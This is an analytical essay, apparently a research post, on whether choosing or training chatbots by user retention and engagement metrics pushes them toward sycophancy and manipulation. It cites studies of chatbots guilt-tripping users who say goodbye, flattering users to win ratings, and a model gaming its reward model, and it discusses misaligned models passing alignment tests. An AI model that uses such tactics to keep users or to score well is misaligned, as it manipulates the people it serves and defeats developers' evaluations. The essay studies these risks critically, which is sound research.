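Hearts are a proxy metric, a quick, plentiful measure that stands in for a slow or rare one. Meta hoped they would stand in for lasting satisfaction, which companies usually track through retention. But in most public accounts, retention isn't the training reward. A single return visit has to be credited to hundreds of messages, the visit depends mostly on things other than the chatbot, and the model may have changed by the time it happens. An A/B test largely avoids these problems because it only compares the averages of two groups of users.

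### One return, hundreds of messages

Suppose a new user gets 200 messages from a chatbot in the first week and is still active in the second. The company has one yes-or-no label for all 200. One message may have solved a problem that had bothered the user for days, ten may have been wrong, and the user has probably forgotten most of the rest. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out how much each message contributed to the user staying active.

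The crudest solution is to give every message the same label, which rewards the ten wrong answers as much as the useful one. This error averages out because wrong answers will be more common among people who left, but only with a great many users.

Suppose two models have true retention rates of 40% and 40.5%, and the better one leads only because all 200 messages it sends each user are warmer, with each message contributing equally. If you knew only whether one user came back, you could guess which model that user had with at best 50.25% accuracy. A single warm message raises the chance of a return by 0.0025 percentage points, and a test would need about 6 billion users in each group to detect that reliably. But with 150,000 users per model, the better model comes out ahead 99.7% of the time, even if nobody knows which messages mattered.

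Training on return visits is more like looking for the effect of warmth in the logs of one model that is warm in a random half of its messages. Nearly every user gets between 80 and 120 warm messages, so users hardly differ in how much warmth they receive. Measuring the effect as precisely as the A/B test does would take 200 times as many users, or 60 million instead of 300,000. The A/B test needs far fewer users because it changes all of a user's messages in the same direction.

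Exact credit assignment isn't always necessary. *UserRL* (2025) trained language-model agents in conversations with simulated users, and found that scoring the whole conversation worked better than giving different turns different scores. But the agent heavily influenced what happened in those conversations, whereas many things besides the model affect whether someone opens an app next week.

### Most of the variation comes from the user's life

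People can stop using a chatbot for reasons outside the conversation, such as exams ending, a holiday, or a friend recommending another app. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* suggests that conversations are a weak predictor of whether people return. The makers of the mental-health chatbot Ash trained a model on 110,000 users to read a person's whole first stretch of activity and predict whether they would write again within three days. Given one user who returned and one who didn't, the model scored the returning user higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also read what users wrote, so some of its accuracy probably reflects the user more than the chatbot. A better model might predict return more accurately.

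Differences between chatbot variants can explain very little of the variation in which users come back. In the earlier example with five variants, whose true retention rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the variant a user had explains only about 0.004% of that variation.

Random assignment gives both arms of an A/B test similar shares of users who have exams or are on holiday. These events still add noise, but the noise shrinks as the number of users grows. Training data from ordinary use is not balanced in this way. Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so an algorithm that reinforces whatever came before a quick return will learn mostly from them.

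### The answer arrives late

Meta's measure of retention takes two weeks to collect, and by then the company may be training a different model. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) describe the same dilemma in recommending content at Spotify. The full reward can take several weeks to observe, which slows learning, while faster measures reflect the long-term goal only imperfectly.

Feedback also becomes less useful as it ages. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' preferences collected up to late September 2024. It picked the preferred response 72.5% of the time on test data from that batch, but only 57% of the time on the October batch. In a separate A/B test, they compared two models trained from the same checkpoint, one on conversations from the latest model's traffic and the other on conversations from older versions. The first achieved 10.6% more engagement depth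 and 1.6% more breadth. Neither result is about retention, but both suggest that a reward that arrives weeks late would be less useful for training.

Measuring retention in an A/B test also takes time, but the candidate model stays the same during the test, so the result still applies to a model the company can ship.

The wait for retention data limits what an A/B test can measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms last between three days and three months, while the platforms care about outcomes over quarters or years. A company that chooses a chatbot by retention is therefore usually using retention over a few weeks as a proxy for the longer-term outcomes it wants.

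### Training on a proxy and testing on engagement

Companies rarely train models on retention because they can learn little about any particular response from return visits. Nie and colleagues didn't train on engagement directly because no formula connects it to the model's weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, since policy gradients need only a score for each response.

Meta's team therefore trained on substitutes. The main reward came from annotators' preferences, because data on users' behavior stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The team tried to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples. The team then A/B tested each finished version on actual engagement.

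The twelfth version shows why the second step matters. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the A/B test, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version had become better at scoring well on the reward model without becoming more engaging. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

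Chai, a companion-chatbot company, divides the work in a similar way. Lu and colleagues describe training reward models on user engagement as a proxy for response quality, then comparing the finished chatbots on retention and engagement over 30 days.

### What Meta's retention figures mean

Retention can also influence training indirectly, by helping a company decide which proxy to train on. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They checked the last of these by comparing users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active on days 8 to 14:

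| First-day signal | Change in the odds of being retained, per 10-point rise |
|---|---|
| Share of hearts | +8% |
| Share of thumbs-up | +5% |
| Share of thumbs-down | −7% |

The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 40% of users stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 41.9%. The analysis controlled for several differences between users, including how many prompts they wrote and how often they generated images on the first day.

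Han and colleagues chose hearts as the reward because hearts had the strongest link to retention. They didn't train on retention itself, which they considered harder to model, but list it among the signals to explore in future.

These figures compare different users, so they don't show whether retention rises when a company makes its model earn more hearts. People who give hearts on their first day may be friendlier, or already fond of the app, and so more likely to stay.

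Even if the link between hearts and retention were entirely causal, it would be weak. Meta's most aggressive training raised the share of messages receiving hearts by 28%, but only from 0.1% to 0.128%. If a 10-percentage-point rise in that share increases the odds of staying by 8%, this increase would raise a 40% retention rate by roughly 0.005 percentage points. A test would need about 1.4 billion users per arm to detect that reliably. The true effect could be larger, or it could be negative if users tire of a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye. Meta's figures support using hearts as a sign that users are satisfied, but not as a way to increase retention.

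### Better proxies for long-term retention

A company can combine several short-term measures instead of relying on one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a method for doing this with slow outcomes such as the effect of job training on lifetime earnings. For a chatbot, it would work like this:

1. The company collects data on past users, including their first-week behavior and whether they were still active six months later.
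2. It fits a model that predicts six-month activity from the first-week measures. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. It runs a one-week A/B test, calculates the index for every user, and compares the average in each arm.

The difference between the arms estimates the effect on six-month retention only under assumptions that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. Assignment in the test must be as good as random. First-week behavior must relate to later activity in the same way for past users and users in the test. And once the company knows a user's first-week behavior and background, knowing which candidate they had must not improve the prediction.

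A manipulative chatbot could easily violate that last assumption. Guilt-tripping might bring people back more often in the first week but make them resentful enough to quit in the third month. Their first week would look like that of happy users, so the index would predict that they will stay. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a change improves the short-term measure but worsens the long-term one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that hidden differences between users can make the index overstate long-term effects. For example, keen users chat more this week and stay longer because they are keen, but the index attributes the longer stay to the chatting.

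The method can still work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested rules for choosing which customers to target and tracked actual revenue for 18 months. After the first month of data, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on the real outcome. A rule that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

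Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, learned from past A/B tests instead of past users. Because each test assigned users at random, a proxy can't look good merely because keen users score highly on it. Tripuraneni and colleagues judge a proxy by how closely its measured effects in a test follow the true effects on the long-term outcome:

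proxy quality = correlation between the true effects × √reliability

The same product determines how far selecting on retention shifts a trait such as flattery. A proxy can therefore fail either because it points in the wrong direction or because it is too noisy.

In 307 tests of a recommendation system, the best combination of three metrics had a quality of 0.30 as a proxy for the long-term outcome. Choosing the best of five candidates by such a proxy would improve that outcome by 1.16 × 0.30, or about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 if the company knew the outcome exactly. The best proxy also depends on the size of the test. A noisy metric that tracks the long-term goal closely can work in a large test, but a steadier metric that tracks it less well works better in a small one.

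Elaborate proxies may not be worth the trouble when choosing between candidates. The workshop participants generally agreed that it is hard to find a better proxy for a long-term metric than its short-term version, such as using active days in the first week to predict active days much later. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

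The exceptions tend to involve content quality. For one group of users, Facebook turned off parts of its ranking system that reduced clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues say chatbots may have a similar problem when a company changes the model or system prompt. If flattery works like clickbait, a company that ran only a short retention test would choose a flattering model that it would have rejected after a two-year test.

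### Systems that have trained on retention

The short-video app Kuaishou did train directly on return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how it used reinforcement learning to shorten the time between sessions. For each request, existing models predicted eight reactions to every candidate video, such as watch time, likes and comments. The new system set the weight of each prediction, and the app showed the six videos with the highest totals.

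The team had to deal with all these difficulties. To reduce noise from users' lives, it divided each return time by a prediction of that return time. It trained separate systems for very active and less active users, so that the very active ones wouldn't dominate. It gave less weight to data on which the current system would behave very differently from the system that collected it. It also added watch time and interactions as extra rewards, because learning from return times alone was inefficient.

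In a live test, Kuaishou compared this system with a standard search method that tries many settings of the weights and focuses on those that score best. After 100 days, users with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, and their seven-day retention was 0.063% higher. Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01% gain in retention is statistically significant on an app of this size.

Kuaishou had an easier problem than a chatbot company does, because its users usually returned within hours or days and its system had to choose only eight numbers, not the wording of every message. Other recommender research has used substitutes for real users' return visits. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) trained on return visits by simulated users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), from Pinterest, defines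 the ideal goal as whether a user returns, then replaces it with rewards for what the user does later, such as clicking or saving further posts.

The clearest example of training a chatbot on retention is Ash. After each of Ash's messages, a value model predicted what the user would do next, from agreeing with the message to returning within one, three or seven days. The developers combined 26 of these predictions into one score, adding those for behavior they wanted and subtracting those for behavior they didn't. They then took Ash's lowest-scoring messages in real conversations, generated alternatives, and trained the chatbot to prefer the best alternative to the worst. In a live test with about 6,700 users per arm, the share who returned within seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points. Total time spent in conversation didn't change significantly.

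Developers can therefore train a chatbot partly on retention, but the predictions of return visits seem to have contributed little. When the developers used only the three predictions of return visits to choose between possible messages, the typical advantage of the chosen message was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for the full score. The gap is partly because the full score adds up 26 predictions instead of three. In simulated conversations, however, the full score also raised predicted retention about twice as much as the three predictions alone, by 1.54 points compared with 0.78.

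Rewarding only the user's agreement raised predicted retention by 1.47 points, 95% of the gain from the full score. The simulated users agreed more but wrote shorter messages and disclosed less, which the developers regard as sycophancy. Rewarding 17 predictions chosen by how strongly they correlated with return visits did no better, at 1.41 points. These numbers come from simulated users and a model's predictions, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their sizes. They suggest that a company could end up training for agreement if return visits are too weak a signal to train on and it picks a substitute only by how well it raises retention.

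### What would move retention into training

The largest chatbots may already have enough users to train on retention. If it takes 60 million people to measure the effect of one habit from ordinary logs, a small company can't train on retention, but one with hundreds of millions of users might be able to. Measuring retention over a shorter window would also help. The classifier that Li and colleagues built at Meta to screen candidates estimates the chance that a user returns within six hours, and a company could also use such estimates as a training reward.

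Better simulated users could remove almost all of the wait. Ash's developers checked their simulations against 43 comparisons from live experiments. The simulated and live results agreed on the direction in 65% of them, which is not clearly better than chance, and in 12 of the 14 where both results were statistically significant. Such a simulation is useful for discarding bad candidates, but a chatbot trained hard against it would probably learn the simulation's mistakes.

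A company could also limit what training adjusts, as Kuaishou did. It could leave the chatbot's model unchanged and train a small system to choose a few settings for each user, such as warmth, message length, and how often to ask a follow-up question. Eight such settings would be much easier to learn from return visits than billions of weights, and they could still change the chatbot's manner substantially.

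Past A/B tests are perhaps the most valuable resource, because they show what caused people to return, not just what correlated with it. A company with hundreds of them could learn which features of a chatbot's messages raise retention and build a reward model from those features. One risk is what a workshop participant called "metric gaming". If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7, which raises activity that day but does little for activity on day 60. Training on a proxy learned from old tests could similarly break the link between the proxy and retention, so the company would still need new tests to check the result. But each test a company runs to choose a model also gives it better data for training the next one.

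## Whether choosing is a weak form of training or a different kind of pressure

Choosing models by user retention may be only a weak form of training on retention, in which case enough choosing should eventually produce the same manipulative chatbot that training would. If it is a different kind of pressure, training might lead to ways of keeping users that choosing would almost never produce.

### MacDermott's argument

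Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that choosing a model differs in kind from training one. His argument is about alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues what its developers intend. A developer might have a long list of training ideas, only one in ten of which produces an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

The developer could use the test to choose a model. They would train one with a random idea, throw it away if it fails, and try another idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test.

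Alternatively, the developer could train against the test by penalizing the model whenever it fails. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around: any misaligned model that fails is only a small change in weights away from a misaligned model that passes. Gradient training works by small changes, so it will probably produce the misaligned model that passes. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%.

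The 50% can be proved from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, as long as the models are random draws and the test's error rates are as stated. The 10% is an intuition about where gradient training would go, and MacDermott presents it as one.

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, whoever manages it probably speaks French, but if you announce the prize and the sentence on a poster, people will look up the translation.

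### The same argument applied to retention

MacDermott doesn't discuss engagement, but we can substitute retention for the test. Suppose a company's teams build chatbots without looking at retention, and the chatbots that keep the most users are usually the most useful. If the company then chooses among them by retention, it is sampling from the models that happen to retain users, so the ordinary link between usefulness and return visits still holds.

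Training on retention reinforces anything that brings users back. If guilt-tripping is easier to increase than usefulness, training will increase guilt-tripping, and the link between retention and usefulness will weaken. The link between goodbyes and good conversations weakened in the same way when Meta trained on heart reactions.

However, the theorem shows only that choosing preserves the link between the score and the trait, and that link may be a bad one. Suppose one candidate in ten influences users, and these candidates are three times as likely as the others to win an A/B test. In 120 tests of five candidates each, 60 of the 600 candidates influence users. Suppose each of the 60 has a one-in-two chance of winning and each of the other 540 has a one-in-six chance. The 60 then win 30 tests and the others win 90, so choosing the winners raises the chance of shipping a chatbot that influences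 users from 10% to 25%.

The sampling is working correctly here. High retention is evidence of influence, so choosing by retention triples the odds of influence, from 1:9 to 1:3, just as MacDermott's test multiplied the odds of alignment by nine.

Choosing is limited by the candidates available. 59% of such groups of five contain no candidate that influences users, so even if an influencing candidate won every test it entered, the chance of shipping one would be only 41%. Training doesn't have this limit, because it can turn a candidate that doesn't influence users into one that does.

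### Picking the highest score

MacDermott's calculation uses a pass mark, but companies often ship the top scorer, which favors traits that are common among the highest scorers. Suppose again that one candidate in ten influences users. The other candidates' retention scores follow a bell curve, and the influencing candidates' scores follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. If the scores contain no measurement error, shipping the first candidate that beats the non-influencing candidates' average gives a 16% chance of shipping an influencing one. Shipping the best of five raises the chance to 22%, and shipping the best of 100 raises it to 52%.

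The same arithmetic works in favor of usefulness if usefulness gives the bigger advantage. What matters is which traits are over-represented among the highest scorers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for choosing among a model's responses and for an idealized form of training. Both methods start with the probability of each response and multiply it by a weight (before rescaling so that the total is 1):

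training: weight = e^(β × reward)

best-of-N: weight = (share of responses that score no higher)^(N−1)

Here β is how hard the training pushes toward the reward. In both cases, sycophancy increases if sycophantic responses have a higher average weight than other responses. If the model never gives sycophantic responses, neither method increases them.

This is probably the best argument that choosing is a weak form of training, but the formulas differ in how much they can raise a response's probability. Choosing the best of N can make a response at most N times as likely, while the weight in training has no fixed limit. If one response in 1,000 is manipulative and training gives it 1,000 times the weight of the others, the model will produce such responses about half the time. Choosing would need about 700 responses to reach the same rate, even if the manipulative ones always won. Best-of-N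 can come close to ideal training, but in the proof in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), N grows exponentially with the length of the response, and no company can build that many chatbots.

The theorem about training also assumes that training adjusts the probability of each response separately. Real training adjusts weights that affect all responses, so a habit rewarded in one kind of conversation can spread to others.

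Experiments confirm that choosing alone can make responses more sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems and told it whether the user liked or disliked each one. They generated up to 32 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The more responses they chose from, the more the feedback followed the user's opinion.

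Papadatos and Freedman then built a sycophancy detector that reads the reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the reward. Choosing responses by this corrected score made the feedback less sycophantic, according to GPT-4, which was separate from the detector. This supports MacDermott's view that a detector remains useful when developers use it to choose. But Papadatos and Freedman chose between responses from one model, not between finished chatbots.

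### When candidates are not random draws

Teams usually look at what worked last time and try something similar, which makes choosing a kind of search. MacDermott concedes this, but argues that developers have long chosen models by their scores on validation data, which is held back from training, and that this causes far less overfitting than training on the same data would.

Recent evidence supports that claim. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026) trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks. They tried 30 random combinations of training settings at a time and picked the best using the same data they reported results on, which textbooks forbid. This inflated scores on every benchmark, but only slightly compared with other sources of randomness, and it barely changed which models ranked highest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*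 (2025) found no harm from overfitting to validation scores in about 60% of the searches it examined.

Fregonara and colleagues drew their settings at random, so they didn't test search. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that researchers see how earlier models did on a test before they design the next one, so each new design can reflect some information about the test. But it also reports that a study of about a hundred machine-learning competitions found little overfitting when it scored the entries on fresh data.

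These studies are only partly relevant to retention. Their validation and test data came from the same source, so only luck could make a model look better than it was. Luck can also distort an A/B test, but the greater worry is that a chatbot may really retain more users by treating them worse. Testing it on new users would confirm the high retention but would not show why users stayed.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a closer example of search. Five AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce one of ten failures in a model, such as sycophancy or deception. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, saw its own score and the other agents' scores, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best method was chosen from roughly 150. Selecting one of 150 takes only 7.2 bits, which understates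 the search because later methods built on earlier ones.

For all ten failures, the winning methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But Chen and colleagues had combined three to five benchmarks into each score. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. A company that searches for higher retention is in a similar position, with one score and many ways to raise it. The search would also be cheap if a reward model predicted retention. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, plus the computing for training.

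Search also makes the strength of each choice matter less, because small gains can accumulate. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models as bundles of beliefs and copied the models that scored well on an imperfect alignment test into the next generation. In the simplest version, stronger selection reached the end state sooner but hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, harmful beliefs that score well on the test.

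In a version of the simulation where 10% of beliefs came from a mostly deceptive group, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. This isn't directly comparable to the rise from 10% to 25% in a single choice, because the 32% includes deceptive beliefs from the other groups, some of which were there from the start.

### When training has already shaped the pool

Choosing among candidates preserves the link between usefulness and retention only if the link already existed in the pool. A company that never trains on retention might still train its candidates on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If this raised the share of candidates that influence users from 10% to 40%, the A/B test from the earlier example would exert the same pressure as before, tripling the odds, but now from 2:3 to 2:1. The chance of shipping an influencing chatbot would then be 67%,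 with most of the damage coming from the training.

Training on data from the platform where models are tested can greatly raise the scores of a pool of candidate models. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard where Meta tested its 27 variants. Raising this data's share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate on similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%.

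Choosing can't easily make up for a bad pool of responses. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, generated 4,096 responses to each, and picked the best using the reward model that had helped train Anthropic's Claude 2. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic, despite 12 bits of selection. With a perfect judge of truthfulness, the figure was about 25%, so both the pool and the reward model contributed to the sycophancy.

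### The case for training on the test

A published reply to MacDermott argues that training on a test can be better than saving it for choosing. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

How the developer trains the models can change both the starting odds that a model is aligned and the ratio of pass rates between aligned and misaligned models. MacDermott's intuition is that training against the test ruins the ratio and leaves the starting odds unchanged, but it might also increase the share of models that are aligned. With starting odds of 1:9 and a ratio of 9, choosing alone gives even odds that the chosen model is aligned. If training makes the test worthless, it still does better than choosing alone as long as more than half of the trained models are aligned. If training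 only reduces the ratio to 3, more than a quarter is enough.

A finished model may be able to fake a test that a half-trained one can't, which is one reason to expect training on the test to produce more aligned models. If having good aims is the easiest way to pass early on, and those aims persist through later training, then training on the test early could help even though the test is useless by the end.

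The reply also questions the claim that training will find the nearest misaligned model that passes, because the result depends on what else the training rewards. If the main training score strongly favors misaligned models that fail, a small penalty for failing may not change them. If the score already favors models that pass, the penalty may hardly matter.

Selection can also be expensive. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. That may be impossible for the largest models. A developer who can afford several runs should also learn from the failures which ideas are bad and stop using them, instead of drawing from the same list each time. Learning from failures in this way is search, so the reply recommends something that weakens MacDermott's theorem.

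The reply's point that Bayes' rule doesn't favor choosing over training is correct, because the rule applies to both. The reply leaves open whether training on a test usually improves the starting odds by enough. Both sides also face the problem that testing makes little difference if a developer's ideas nearly all work or nearly all fail. MacDermott accepts this and says the argument matters when some ideas work and others don't.

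Training a chatbot on return visits could make it more useful as well as more manipulative, since people also come back for good explanations. Which increases more depends on which is easier to produce. The Ash simulations are a bad sign, because rewarding agreement alone raised predicted retention almost as much as rewarding the full score did. If agreeing with people is that effective, training may raise retention without ever making the chatbot more useful.

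### An experiment that would tell the views apart

Choosing among models is a different kind of pressure from training when a company has only a few candidates, built them without engagement data, and doesn't use the results to design the next ones. The company can then only pick a model it already has, and choosing among n candidates makes any kind of model at most n times as likely as it was before selection. Choosing becomes more like training as the number of candidates grows and as designers build on earlier winners. Most companies are probably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured where.

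Sharma and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a direct comparison. They used the Claude 2 reward model both to choose among up to 32 responses and to train with reinforcement learning. One measure was how often a model repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. This fell with choosing but rose during training. That fits the view that choosing and training differ in kind, but the comparison used different starting models and prompts, and didn't match how far each method moved the model.

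A better experiment would start with one chatbot and one reward model that predicts return visits:

1. For each message, generate 64 responses and send the one with the highest score. This moves the chatbot by at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence per response.
2. Train a copy of the chatbot on the same reward model until its responses have moved by the same KL divergence.
3. Put both versions through the same conversations, including some where the user says goodbye or asks for praise for a bad plan. Raters who don't know which version they are reading count the manipulative replies.

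If the manipulation rates are about equal, choosing is a weak form of training, at least for responses. If the trained version manipulates more, especially in ways the original almost never did, training adds something that choosing doesn't. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate would take about 700 conversations per version. Because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, the experiment should also compare versions with equal predicted retention.

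The same comparison for whole chatbots would be more expensive because each choice ships only one candidate, so researchers would have to repeat it with many pools to get a reliable average. They could also have some teams design new candidates after seeing the previous scores and others design them without seeing any. If the teams that saw the scores produced chatbots as manipulative as the trained ones, keeping retention out of the gradient would offer little protection against manipulation.

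## Whether selection alone can make user-influencing behavior last

Even a company that never trains on engagement still makes a choice at every launch. In the example with five variants, one such choice raised the user-influencing trait by 0.47 standard deviations, which few users would notice. For the trait to build up over many launches, or to stay in the product after the company stops choosing on engagement, four conditions have to hold:

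1. The candidates differ in how much of the trait they have.
2. Candidates with more of it tend to score higher on the engagement metric.
3. The next generation of candidates inherits at least part of it.
4. No other test or decision selects against it strongly enough to cancel the gain.

The first three are the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection. The fourth matters because a company, unlike nature, can notice a trait it dislikes and remove it on purpose.

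### How much candidates differ

Models that start from the same base can end up with very different levels of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, and after a correct answer had the user object without evidence. The sycophancy rate is how often a model switched to a wrong answer.

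The researchers used preference training on one open model, OLMo-3-7B. This method uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the rejected one. The sycophancy rate reached 35% when a large model wrote the preferred responses and a small one wrote the rejected ones, but was 0.6% when the two swapped roles. A company's candidate models would usually differ less than the models produced by these two opposite recipes.

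Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, took similar measurements at 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. They showed each model a short moral account and wrote its first verdict for it, so that every model had the same answer to defend. In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The chance that Hermes-3 would drop the verdict was 12% after the user made a neutral remark and 94% after the user disagreed. For Meta's chat model, which has the same base, it rose only from 49% to 60%. Two candidate models can also give in equally often on average but on different questions, so a short sycophancy test may miss the difference.

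Studies disagree about when this behavior first appears. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models already tend to adopt a claim in the prompt, but rarely drop their own answer when the user objects. Every model they tested from later stages of training dropped its answer. Huang and Cai usually found both habits before those later stages, perhaps partly because their models were defending answers they hadn't produced. Either way, the finished models that reach an A/B test will usually have some sycophancy for selection to act on.

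### Whether influencing users raises the metric

People seem to like chatbots that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed some participants' actions about as often as commercial models do, and endorsed other participants' actions less often.

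Participants who used the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. A company choosing between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the sycophantic one.

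People who say they would return to a chatbot may not do so, and ratings don't always match use. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a strongly sycophantic chatbot higher for respect than an objective one, with averages of 4.47 and 3.66. But they exchanged about as many messages with each, 3.28 per discussion with the sycophantic chatbot and 3.57 with the objective one. An A/B test on ratings would have favored the sycophantic version, while one on conversation length would have found little difference.

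Manipulative replies to a user's goodbye have a clearer effect on use, at least in the short term. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp found that these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The replies also made them more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. This is some evidence that selecting on long-term retention could work against the tactic.

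The tactic also works only when users say goodbye. Users did this in about 12% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share was over half in very long conversations, so manipulative farewells would mostly reach an app's heaviest users.

The main counterargument is that people also return to what is useful, which is OpenAI's stated reason for tracking return visits. Some gains in retention seem unrelated to flattery. At the companion-chatbot company Chai, Lu and colleagues ran conversations with three small models, one of which was chosen at random for each reply. The mixture was more engaging than any of the three alone and kept more users than the much larger GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues think this is because the conversations became more varied.

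But selection can favor a model that influences users even if that influence isn't the main reason people return. Candidates that have all passed the same tests of intelligence may well be about equally useful, in which case even a small effect of influence on return rates could determine which one is selected.

There is also evidence that more use isn't always better for people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a metric that counts use can't distinguish people who are doing well from people who are not.

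### Choosing at every message

The clearest demonstration that choosing can raise engagement without changing a chatbot's weights is from Chai in 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that is tiny by current standards. The method had three steps:

1. The company labeled past messages using its logs. One label recorded whether the user kept talking after a message, and another whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.
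2. It trained a small reward model to predict these labels.
3. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

In a 30-day A/B test, Irvine and colleagues compared a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none. All changes are relative to that last version.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
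|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper's abstract reports an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest increase in the paper's results is 54%, in a test that also changed the chatbot.

Picking one of four replies takes at most 2 bits, so picking ten replies over a conversation takes at most 20. OpenAI's choice of what to launch in April 2025 took at most 2.6. The KL divergence also adds up over the conversation, at 0.92 bits per reply.

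Choosing among replies at every message can also produce behavior that choosing among finished models can't. A reward model that predicts whether the user will keep talking can recognize a goodbye and favor a manipulative reply at that moment. The need for this timing was one reason to doubt that selection could teach manipulation. Most of the time the four replies might score about the same, but when the user is about to leave, one that makes them feel guilty could score much higher than the rest. The chatbot would only have to write such a reply occasionally.

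However, this isn't selection alone. The chatbot's weights stay the same, but the reward model learned the sense of timing through gradient training on engagement data.

A company can also use retention to choose its reward model, much as retention helped Meta choose hearts as a training reward. Chai trained each of its three reward models only on what users did soon after a message. But a company that wanted long conversations would choose the first, and one that wanted users to return a month later would choose the third.

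Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the chosen replies were more manipulative. Much of the gain could have come harmlessly from avoiding the worst of the four replies, since GPT-J often writes poor ones. In another test, they trained reward models on users' ratings of one to four stars. Choosing replies by their predicted chance of getting at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while choosing them by their predicted chance of getting four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%. Avoiding bad replies therefore seems to have mattered more than finding exceptional ones.

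### How the next model inherits a trait

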